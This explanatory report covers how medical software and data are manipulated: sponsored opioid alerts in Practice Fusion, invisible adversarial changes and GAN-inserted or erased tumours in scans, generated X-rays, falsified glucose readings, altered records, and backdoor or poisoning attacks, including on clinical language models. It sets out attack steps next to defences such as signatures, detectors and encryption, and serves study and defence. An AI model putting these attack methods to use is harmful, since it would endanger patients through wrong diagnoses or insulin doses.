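In December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it had analysed. That doesn't prove the drugs worked less well, because the patients who received them may have had pain that was harder to treat. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme. Practice Fusion sent material for a legal review but left out the programme's commercial purpose, and the alerts continued for more than two years.

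Practice Fusion later admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In the charges, prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts on this basis. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because doctors who see more patients in pain would receive more alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway.

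Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, made a better comparison. They used Medicare records to follow 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion before the scheme began, along with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table gives the average number of prescription claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's products:

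| Doctors | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Users of other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as the authorities tightened opioid policy, but it fell less among Practice Fusion users. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimated that Practice Fusion users made 5.9% more claims in 2016–2018 than they otherwise would have, or about 0.8 per doctor per year. Over three years, that comes to roughly 13,000 extra claims among the doctors studied. The prosecutors' figure of tens of thousands is plausible because the software had many more users than those studied, and Medicare covers only some of their patients.

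The difference grew to 11.6% in 2019–2021, after Practice Fusion had removed the alert. Li and Zhou think that doctors had formed a habit. The number of patients receiving long-acting opioids had risen while the average supply per patient had not, and doctors who moved to another city, where they would have met mostly new patients, showed a similar effect. These findings make it less likely that the difference came from patients who had become addicted and kept asking for the drugs.

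These estimates assume that prescribing in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the alert. The groups did not differ significantly in claims for short-acting opioids, which the scheme was not meant to promote, and this gives the assumption some support. But Li and Zhou knew which software each doctor had adopted, not which doctors saw or followed an alert. The later result is less certain than the earlier one because the groups had more time to diverge for unrelated reasons.

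### What happened to patients

Much less is known about harm to patients. Li and Zhou found that areas with 1% more Practice Fusion adopters had about 0.5% more Medicare patients in opioid treatment programmes in 2020 and 2021. Medicare began covering these programmes only in 2020, so there are no earlier figures for comparison, and Li and Zhou treat the result as a correlation. Neither they nor the prosecutors estimated how many people became addicted, overdosed or died because of the alerts.

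The companies had the data to study some of these questions while the alerts were running. According to the charges, they instead presented a poster at a public symposium reporting that the share of care plans that mentioned opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. The poster left out what doctors had prescribed and the marketing department's role.

### The settlement and Purdue's guilty plea

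In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, as set out in the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*:

- a criminal fine of $25.4 million
- nearly $1 million in forfeited proceeds
- about $113.4 million to the federal government in a civil settlement
- up to $5.2 million to states that chose to take part

The total covers more than the opioid alert, so it does not measure the harm that alert did. The civil settlement also covered allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts and a claim that Practice Fusion had obtained government certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do. The company admitted only the opioid scheme.

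The court papers called the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". Within days Reuters, citing unnamed sources, identified it as Purdue. The Los Angeles Times noted that in 2017 researchers from Purdue and Practice Fusion had publicly described a pain tool with identical features. In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion to violate the federal law against kickbacks, confirming that it was the sponsor. Purdue's chairman admitted that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of extended-release opioids, according to the Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

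On 28 April 2026, a judge sentenced Purdue to a $3.5 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture for this and other crimes (Department of Justice, *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*). The sentence cleared the way for a wider settlement that would replace Purdue with a company devoted to the public good (Mulvihill, 2026, *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*).

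Steven Mack, a former Practice Fusion sales executive, admitted deleting hundreds of files to obstruct the investigation. In May 2024 he received a year's probation and a $20,000 fine, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG's *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024)).

### Was it just bribery?

This was arguably an ordinary kickback that happened to involve software. Prosecutors charged it as one, and Purdue admitted in the same plea that it had paid two doctors, through its speaker programme, to write more prescriptions. Nobody hacked Practice Fusion or deceived a machine-learning model. The patients' records could be accurate, and the rules could run as their designers intended.

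The alert affected doctors differently from a direct payment, although the objection is right about the motive and the crime. A doctor who takes a drug company's money knows about it, but the providers who saw the alert received nothing and did not know that anyone had paid for it, so they had no reason to discount the advice. Purdue also paid little, about $10 for each of the 97,000 providers reached in the first five months. In 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that sponsored influence on clinical decisions raised legal issues that a banner advertisement did not.

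If Practice Fusion's staff had written that menu through carelessness, without payment, doctors would have seen the same bad advice, but a law against kickbacks would not have applied. Conversely, a vaccine manufacturer had paid for an earlier Practice Fusion alert, and a sponsored reminder can benefit patients if it follows sound guidelines. Banning secret payments removes a reason to corrupt the rules, but someone still has to check them.

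Defences against outsiders do not perform that check. Passwords, encryption and intrusion detection help stop people from changing software without permission, but Practice Fusion had the right to change its own product. This left doctors as the main safeguard. Prictor (2022), in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, criticises light regulation of decision support for placing this burden on individual clinicians. Doctors with the least experience of the drugs were the easiest to influence. Li and Zhou estimate that the alert raised claims by about 18% among doctors who had made none for long-acting opioids in 2015, and had no effect on those who had made about three.

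Individual practices could hardly have noticed an increase of less than one claim per doctor per year. An insurer could have found it by comparing thousands of doctors who used different software, as Li and Zhou later did. More simply, an independent pain specialist could have compared the menu with the CDC guideline before launch.

It is unclear how many other vendors have sold influence over their alerts. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* examined six settlements with health record vendors, totaling $379.8 million, and only one involved influencing doctors to prescribe opioids. Prictor still sees no reason to think the scheme was an isolated incident, given Practice Fusion's deals with other drug companies. Prictor also says it is unclear how the scheme came to light, and that whistleblowers have been crucial in similar cases.

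Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert. In 2022 prosecutors alleged that the company had denied this organisation adequate access to information and witnesses and failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an eleven-week extension, according to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

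## Altered and fabricated medical scans

The Practice Fusion alerts could give bad advice even when a patient's record was accurate, because the vendor had built a sponsor's interests into the rules. A doctored scan, by contrast, no longer shows what is inside the patient, so it can mislead a careful radiologist or diagnostic software that works as its makers intended.

An attacker can change many pixels in a scan very slightly, so that software misreads it while people see no difference. An attacker can also add or erase a tumour in a real patient's scan, which misleads doctors too, or use an image generator to produce a complete X-ray of a person who does not exist. The evidence on all three comes from experiments, and none of the studies below changed a real patient's treatment.

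### Changes too small to see

To turn a scan into an adversarial example, the attacker starts with the image x, whose correct diagnosis is y, and looks for a set of pixel changes δ:

choose δ to maximise L(θ; x + δ, y), with |δ(p)| ≤ ε for every pixel p

As before, L is the model's error and θ its learned numbers. The attack leaves θ unchanged and adjusts the image to make the error large. The bound ε limits the change to each pixel so that the alteration stays invisible. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.02 allows each pixel to change by up to about 5 of the 255 steps of grey in an ordinary image file.

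Such small changes are enough because an image has so many pixels. A simple model might multiply each of 50,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, add up the results, and report disease if the total is above zero. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers the rest by the same amount, every change increases the total, which rises by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.004. Real networks are far more complicated, but many of their parts behave like this simple model when the input changes only slightly, which is the usual explanation for why the attack works on them.

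Against a real network, the attacker calculates for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the error, takes a small step in that direction, brings any pixel that has moved too far back within the bound, and repeats. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, ran 20 rounds of this with ε set to 0.02. They attacked three models of their own, built to resemble leading systems of the time, which looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of skin. They also tried a visible patch, a calculated pattern that works like a sticker on any image. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly:

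| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, calculated on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, calculated on a stand-in | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch calculated on a stand-in | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image of the other class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row shows that covering part of the image did limited damage by itself, so most of the effect came from the calculation.

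The stand-in model had the same architecture as the model under attack, which most outsiders wouldn't know. But they may be able to guess it, because developers of medical models often start from the same few networks, already trained on everyday photographs. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* found that attackers can exploit this practice by calculating a single disruptive pattern from ordinary photographs, without any of the medical images used in training.

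Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a doctor who looks at an invisibly altered image will see that the software is wrong, because the visible signs of disease or health are still there. Invisible changes are therefore most dangerous where software decides alone. The US Food and Drug Administration first allowed a diagnostic image system to do so in April 2018. Invisible changes are also hard to catch in borderline cases, because specialists already disagree about those.

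*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 study of malaria microscopy, reviews earlier work and concludes that medical models remain highly susceptible to such changes.

### The billing motive

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article in *Science*, that few people have a reason to confuse a radiologist's software for its own sake, but many have a reason to influence an insurer's. US insurers use software to screen claims, and doctors and hospitals already shape what they submit to it. Some practise upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. In a milder example of shaping a claim, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination,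 and to bill for its component diseases instead. The codes on such a claim are all accurate, but the doctor has chosen them to get the desired output from the software.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe how the same contest could extend to images. Suppose an insurer pays for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms the need. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer then checks that each photograph matches the patient, which is feasible because skin, retinas and X-rays can be almost as individual as fingerprints. The dermatologist responds by submitting a photograph of the right patient's mole with invisible changes, and it passes the identity check.

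Insurers and drug companies, like doctors, can have a motive to alter scans. In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that alters mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company that alters scans taken after treatment so that software measures smaller tumours.

All of these scenarios require an insurer or regulator to let image software make decisions. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), published alongside the *Science* article, Finlayson conceded that he could find none that did and that image attacks were therefore not very realistic yet. He also thought people were unlikely to use them to hurt patients, since pacemakers had been hackable for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to hack them.

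Finlayson thought that many doctors who would never submit a fake image might rotate a real one slightly or pick the most favourable of several. Rotation alone can change a model's output, and a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. Such manipulation seems more likely than adding calculated noise, because it takes little skill and is easy to deny.

Recamara (2026), in *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect*, reports that health insurers are strengthening their defences as the threat of synthetic fraud grows. This shows that insurers fear such fraud, but it is not evidence that anyone has obtained a payment with an altered scan.

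### Adding and erasing tumours

A doctor's second look offers much less protection if the image itself shows a tumour that isn't there. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds or removes signs of lung cancer in CT scans. A CT scan is a three-dimensional X-ray image made of small cubes called voxels, and a lung scan can contain more than 157 million of them.

The software uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two models trained against each other. During training, the team took a small block of tissue from a real scan and blanked out its centre. The first model, the generator, filled the gap. The second, the discriminator, was trained to distinguish the filled block from the original, and the team used the results to improve the generator. The team trained one generator on blocks containing nodules 10 to 16 millimetres wide, so it always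 filled the gap with a large nodule, a possible sign of cancer. The team trained a second generator on blocks with tiny harmless nodules, so it filled the gap with healthy-looking tissue.

To alter a patient's scan, the software:

1. finds a suitable place in the lung, or the nodule to be erased
2. cuts out a block around it and blanks the centre
3. has the generator fill the gap to fit the surrounding tissue
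4. matches the scan's scale and graininess, and pastes the block back

The block makes up roughly 0.02% of the scan, and the rest still shows the patient's own body. The third step makes the result convincing. When the team simply pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, a radiologist recognised all ten as fakes from signs such as severed airways and mismatched graininess. However, the same radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

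Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They did not know about the tampering when they read the first 80. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans the software had added it to, and declared 94% of those whose cancer it had erased to be healthy. A more detailed count in the same paper gives a slightly lower success rate for erased cancer, which went unnoticed in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. A prize-winning cancer-screening model also misclassified nearly all the altered scans.

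Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them the last 20 scans. The radiologists still misread 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with erased cancer. The paper's results section gives 70% and 90%, apparently because those figures include the screening model as a fourth reader. This round had only five scans of each kind, so 60% is 9 of 15 readings, and one or two different answers would change it noticeably. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general conclusion that a warning helped somewhat with added tumours.

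A larger study of mammograms found a weaker effect. Zhou and colleagues used images from 1,284 women and trained generators to insert or remove cancerous tissue. A diagnostic model had classified 363 images correctly, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removal misled the model in 42 of 44 cases and insertion in 209 of 319. Even in the unaltered images, the model had found only 44 of the 74 cancers.

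Five breast radiologists judged only whether each mammogram was real, and they spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Zhou and colleagues then showed them pairs of real and altered images to teach them the differences. Afterwards, two of the five were significantly worse at recognising real images as real. Such training can therefore make doctors distrust genuine scans, which would also delay treatment.

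### X-rays of nobody

Building CT-GAN required a collection of scans and knowledge of machine learning, but anyone can now get a plausible X-ray by typing a request to a chatbot. In a study published in the journal *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues tested whether radiologists can recognise such images, often called deepfakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises the study, which involved 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them generated.

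The first set contained 154 X-rays of various parts of the body, including 77 generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The radiologists first assessed the quality of the images and made diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images. This percentage is the share of radiologists who became suspicious, not the share of fakes they identified.

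Once the radiologists knew that some images were fake, they correctly distinguished real from fake 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Guessing would have given about 50%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by the chest X-ray generator RoentGen, the average was 70%. Years of experience made no measurable difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others.

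The researchers also gave the first set to four AI models. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. The two top-scoring models came from the company whose model made the fakes, so their scores may not hold for images from other generators. On the RoentGen images, the models' scores ranged from 52% to 89%.

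Accuracy of 75% would be far too low for routine screening because of the base-rate problem described for fake profiles. If 100 of a hospital's 100,000 X-rays were fake, radiologists who correctly identified 75% of both fake and genuine X-rays would catch 75 fakes and wrongly suspect 24,975 genuine ones. Their judgment is more useful when someone already has a reason to doubt an X-ray, as in a disputed injury claim.

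The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, unusually straight spines, symmetrical lungs and clean fractures. These clues may not last, because developers have released newer image generators since the study, which ran from April to August 2025.

### How an attacker would reach a scan

Cheating an insurer or a court with a generated X-ray does not require access to a hospital, because claimants can supply the image themselves. This is the easiest of the attacks discussed here. Tordjman, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), lists possible uses as insurance claims, litigation and Munchausen syndrome, a disorder in which people feign illness. The victim is usually whoever pays the claim, although a patient who feigns illness may also receive harmful treatment.

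Changing another person's scan is harder, because the attacker has to reach it between the scanner and the radiologist. Mirsky and colleagues tested one route in a working hospital, with its permission. They took about 30 seconds to hide a small device on the connection between a CT scanner and the image archive, and then scanned a medical dummy. The device could read the scan because the network sent it unencrypted. The test showed that an intruder could access the images, but nobody tested the entire attack, from a patient in the scanner to a wrong diagnosis. The radiologists in the reading study worked with scans that the team had altered beforehand.

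An intruder could also get in over the internet. In 2019 a quick search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers reachable online. Those counts are old, and a reachable server does not necessarily let strangers change its files. As with the data poisoning described earlier, staff with legitimate access would not need to break in.

### A missed tumour and an invented one

The radiologists in the CT-GAN study agreed that about a third of the added cancers called for an immediate biopsy or surgery, and that all required follow-up. A patient could therefore undergo an invasive procedure for a disease they did not have. Even without one, the patient might face months of repeat scans and the fear of dying. That would be enough to achieve some attackers' aims, and Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a political candidate who withdraws from an election after a false diagnosis.

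An invented tumour leads to further tests, some of which would probably expose it. A biopsy would find no cancer, and a scan at another hospital would show no nodule. But an attacker who still controlled the archive could also alter later scans, and the team found that its software could make a false nodule appear to grow.

When a tumour is erased from a scan, the patient gets an all-clear and no further tests. The cancer keeps growing, and the patient may not have another scan until symptoms appear. Removal is therefore probably the more dangerous attack, and the radiologists also found it harder to recognise after the warning. The harm from a delay depends on the cancer and on how soon someone finds it, which none of these experiments measured.

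Attackers could also harm patients whose scans they never touched. Mirsky and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which criminals alter a few scans and demand money to reveal which ones. Until the hospital knew which scans had been altered, it would have reason to doubt every scan in its archive and might have to repeat many of them.

### Signing and encrypting scans

A digital signature would let the hospital in that example check its archive without paying. When the scanner produces an image, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, which it stores with the image. The radiologist's software recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. An attacker who alters the image cannot produce a valid new signature without the secret key.

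Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which hospitals store a hash of each image when it is captured and later compare it with the hash of the image that the diagnostic software receives. This fails if attackers can access the stored hashes, because they could then replace the original hash with one for the altered image.

Signing protects against invisible changes, added or erased tumours, and generated scans inserted into the archive, if the tampering happens after capture. It cannot show that the original image was accurate. The signature will still be valid if an eye doctor sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens or a dermatologist chooses a convenient angle. Malicious software on the scanner's computer might also alter the image before it is signed. The radiologist's software must warn about missing signatures as well as false ones, or an attacker can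 avoid detection by deleting the signature.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supported digital signatures in 2019, and some suppliers offered the feature, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital archive use it. Seven years later, Tordjman and colleagues still recommend that hospitals introduce signatures, along with staff training, watermarks, records of each image's origin and automated detectors, according to heise online's *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images*.

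Encryption would have stopped the hidden device from reading or usefully altering the scans in transit, but not an employee with a password or an intruder who reached the archive itself. The supplier of the hospital's archive software, which has more than 2,000 installations, told Mirsky and colleagues that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". This is partly because some old scanners and databases do not support encryption, so some hospitals would have to replace equipment.

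A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. Tampering disrupts the signal, and the disruption can show which part of the image someone changed. But adding a watermark also changes the image slightly. Mirsky and colleagues note that this may interfere with diagnosis, and *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* treats watermarks as a possible attack on diagnostic models. A digital signature stored separately from the pixels avoids this problem.

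### Robust training and detectors

Developers can also make the diagnostic model harder to mislead. In adversarial training, they attack their own model while it learns:

θ̂ = arg min Σ max L(θ; x + δ, y)

The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change δ for each training image, and the outer part adjusts θ to reduce the error on those altered images. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues noted in 2019 that general defences of this kind made models less accurate on ordinary images. This loss of accuracy is serious in medicine. If a screening programme examines 1,000 people with cancer and the defended model's detection rate is two percentage points lower, the model misses 20 more cancers, even if no one attacks it.

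Adversarial training does not protect against scans from which a tumour has been convincingly erased. The altered scan shows healthy lungs, so even a perfectly accurate model would report them as healthy. To catch such images, hospitals need a way to tell where the pixels came from.

Detectors look for traces that generators leave in images. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduced a collection of images from twelve generators, covering six types of medical imaging, and a detector that outperformed human experts on several of those types. Detectors built for ordinary photographs may not work on scans. A method that recognises a camera's characteristic noise did not work on the CT-GAN images without adaptation, because the mathematical reconstruction of a CT image changes the noise. *CTForensics* (2026), which tests detectors on 75,990 images from ten CT generators, likewise concludes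 that CT scans need their own detectors.

Testing across many generators matters because an attacker can choose one that the detector has never seen. Because few scans are fake, a detector can also raise many false alarms for each fake it catches. Detectors may therefore be more practical where a false alarm does less harm, such as when an insurer reviews a suspicious claim or researchers screen X-rays for a training collection. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) examines the training-collection setting.

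Radiologists can check for wholly generated images more simply by comparing a new scan with the patient's earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues expect that previous images and clinical notes would quickly reveal a substitute. The comparison works less well against an added tumour, because real tumours can also appear between scans and the rest of the image still matches the patient.

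## False sensor readings and altered patient records

A false glucose reading is harder to recognise than a doctored scan. A person with diabetes may have 100 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL) before lunch and 180 after it, and neither number would look odd. Hospital records contain many other values that vary in this way, such as heart rates, blood pressures and laboratory results, and software uses them to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or death.

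### From a glucose sensor to an insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and too much can kill them. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it to a phone app by Bluetooth. In the kind of system researchers have attacked, the app forwards the readings to a server, along with records of the patient's meals and recent insulin doses. A model on the server predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The app recommends a dose based on that prediction, and the patient injects it or a pump delivers it.

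A simplified calculation, for illustration only, shows how a false reading becomes a wrong dose:

correction dose = (predicted glucose − target) / correction factor

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL and the factor is 50. If the prediction from accurate readings is 100, the patient needs no correction. If false readings raise the prediction to 180, the app recommends (180 − 110)/50 = 1.4 units. That dose would lower the patient's real glucose by about 70, from 100 to 30. Glucose below about 70 is too low, and at 30 a person can have a seizure or lose consciousness. Real apps may also account for insulin still active from earlier doses, and a patient who feels unwell can eat sugar unless asleep.

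### The attack on glucose predictions

Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, simulated this attack with data from six patients. The attacker wanted the model to predict high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low. The attacker did not know how the model worked and could change only the sensor readings, but could see the meal and dose records stored on the phone, which helped keep the false readings believable.

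A program searched for false readings that would mislead the model. It could choose values from 125 to 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and from 180 to 499 for one who had recently eaten. The lower limits are the points at which glucose counts as high, and 499 was the highest reading in the data. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly predicted high glucose, for the least and most vulnerable patients:

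| True glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

These rates do not show how often a patient would receive a dangerous dose, because the study measured predictions, not doses. A fasting prediction of 130 counts as a success for the attacker, but in the example above it would add only 0.4 units. The researchers also edited stored data rather than intercepting a working sensor, which they assumed an attacker could do through known Bluetooth flaws. They used a published prediction model because the maker of the commercial app they had in mind keeps its model secret.

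These readings were wrong, whereas an invisibly altered scan still shows the right diagnosis. The model mostly followed the false readings, as a simple formula with no machine learning would have done. The main weakness is therefore that the app accepts sensor readings as correct, which a better prediction model would not change.

Different companies often make the sensor, phone, app and pump, so responsibility for that weakness is divided. Elnawawy and colleagues examined 20 medical AI products approved in the United States and found that even manufacturers who considered security rarely considered the devices connected to their product.

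### Catching false readings

Follow-up work looked at why some patients were easier to attack. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, added six patients and scored the danger of each false prediction:

risk = severity × (true prediction − false prediction)²

The severity weight was 32 when the model misclassified normal glucose as high and 64 when it misclassified low glucose as high. Raising a prediction from 90 to 210 therefore scores 32 × 120² = 460,800, and raising it from 60 to 210 scores 64 × 150² = 1,440,000. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to specialists.

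Three of the 12 patients were clearly less vulnerable, and two of those three had the highest proportion of normal readings in their group. Twelve patients are too few to establish a wider pattern, but if there is one, people whose diabetes is poorly controlled would be both the easiest to attack and the most dependent on the software.

The team then trained anomaly detectors, programs that check each reading before the prediction model uses it. Training them only on the three less vulnerable patients raised recall, the share of false readings caught, by 27.5% for one detector and 16.8% for another, probably because erratic but genuine readings from the other patients had led these detectors to accept almost any reading. A third detector caught every false reading with either kind of training.

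*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with hospital data on deaths and sepsis as well as glucose. Recall rose by 16.2% on average against black-box attacks but by only 3.93% against white-box ones. One type of detector also raised more false alarms, although the earlier study had found little or no increase. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would interrupt the patient about three times a day, and many people would soon ignore it.

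The attacker in these tests did not know that a detector existed. An attacker who knew could choose readings that the detector accepts, or change readings gradually. *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT* tests such gradual attacks on patient sensors, but it counts any change smaller than half a standard deviation as normal variation, so its detector does not learn to flag changes that small. If a patient's glucose has a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, an attacker could add almost 20 mg/dL to every reading. In the example above, this would add up to 0.4 units of insulin to each correction dose.

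A finger-prick test offers an independent check, since the attacker in the 2024 study could not alter results that patients typed in themselves. An app could prompt patients for one before any correction that a recent meal does not explain. This would inconvenience patients, but it would work even against an attacker who knew all about the detector.

### Altering a hospital record

Hospital risk models combine many more inputs, and an attacker has to keep them consistent with one another. In the notation used for scans, the task becomes:

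choose δ to maximise L(θ; x + δ, y), with x + δ medically possible

Here x is the patient's record and δ represents the changes to it. Limiting the size of each change is no longer enough, because adding a small fraction to a diagnosis code, unlike adding it to a pixel value, produces an invalid value. Some values are valid individually but impossible together, such as a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic. Software can reject records with invalid codes or combinations, and a nurse may notice a heart rate that does not fit the patient.

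These constraints narrow the attacker's choices but still leave many. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems (2025)* tried six attack methods at seven strengths on a model that uses 50 answers to a US health survey to predict death. All 42 combinations produced altered answers that passed the study's medical checks, though not all of them necessarily changed the prediction. *SurvAttack (2024)* used an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical concepts, to guide changes to records used by models that predict survival.

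The entries that matter most vary by model. In a simple risk score, the effect of an entry is its weight multiplied by how far an attacker can plausibly move it. Suppose a score adds 0.5 points for each unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients, and 0.02 points for each heartbeat per minute. Lowering lactate from 4 to 2 removes 1 point, while lowering the heart rate from 110 to 95 removes only 0.3. Age may have a large weight, but it is hard to falsify plausibly because hospitals know their patients' dates of birth. In more complex models, the weight of one entry depends on the others, so researchers have to attack the model to find its weak points.

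Small changes to many entries in a patient's record can add up, as they can with the pixels of a scan. The security audit by Eniolade included models that predict death in intensive care from six vital signs, age and sex. The audit shifted inputs by 0.05 standard deviations, or one beat per minute if heart rates have a standard deviation of 20. This lowered the AUC of a logistic regression, a simple weighted score, by 0.233, and that of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, by 0.676. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the forest's fell to 0.324 or lower. Guessing gives 0.5, so the forest tended to rate survivors as at higher risk than patients who died. Before the attack, however, its predicted probabilities had been far more accurate than those of the logistic regression.

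A third model, which had undergone adversarial training, performed no worse under attack. Eniolade cautions that this may be because the attack was calculated on a simpler stand-in and so missed the model's weak points. All these figures are rough because each comes from only 100 patients. As described, the attack also shifts age and sex, which produces records that no real patient could have.

The AI agents that ran the audit received each attack as step-by-step pseudocode, so the experiment shows they can carry out a specified test, not that they can decide what to test. An older model, GPT-4o, completed only 11 of its 18 runs. In the others it stopped early, made an arithmetic error or produced an empty file. The audit did not test for poisoned training data.

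### Poisoned training records

An attacker can trigger a backdoor in a poisoned risk model without falsifying any measurement. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of missing values in a record as the trigger for a model that predicts death. Every hospital record has gaps, because doctors order only some tests, so a particular set of gaps attracts little attention. Checking whether each number is plausible would not expose the attack, since the remaining numbers can all be true. Models that read doctors' notes are also vulnerable. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a successful backdoor attack on four clinical language models that predict deaths in hospital.

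Abtahi and colleagues explain why a few hundred poisoned samples might be enough even in a very large dataset. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however many clean samples there are. But the success rates they collected come from laboratory tests on images, text and simulated scheduling, not on risk scores based on vital signs and laboratory values. The figure of 100 to 500 samples is therefore a reason to test models that produce such scores, but it doesn't show how easily they fail.

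One hypothetical scenario from Abtahi and colleagues is a hospital version of the fake-profile attack. An attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations enters these stories in the patients' records, and the hospital later trains its diagnostic models on them. The attack would cost an estimated $20,000 to $200,000. No one is known to have tried it, and the scenario has the paper's lowest confidence rating. Its most realistic element is how hard the attack would be to detect. To find coordinated visits, a hospital would have to compare many patients' records, and many hospitals avoid such analysis for fear of breaking privacy law.

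### One dishonest hospital in joint training

In federated learning, the simplest way to combine the hospitals' updates is to average them:

new θ = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Each Δ is the change one hospital proposes to the model's numbers. With 50 hospitals, a dishonest one has only a fiftieth of the influence, but it can multiply its update by 50 to compensate. The central server can limit the size of updates or ignore extreme ones. The attacker then has to keep its update within the normal range, and Abtahi and colleagues consider existing defences inadequate against attackers who do this carefully.

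Honest updates also vary widely, because a children's hospital and a cancer centre, for example, treat different patients. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that this variation makes malicious updates harder to detect. Poisoned records are easier to spot at their source. If 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 records, and 250 of one hospital's records are poisoned, those make up 0.025% of the total but 1.25% of that hospital's records. However, only that hospital can look for them, and it may be the attacker.

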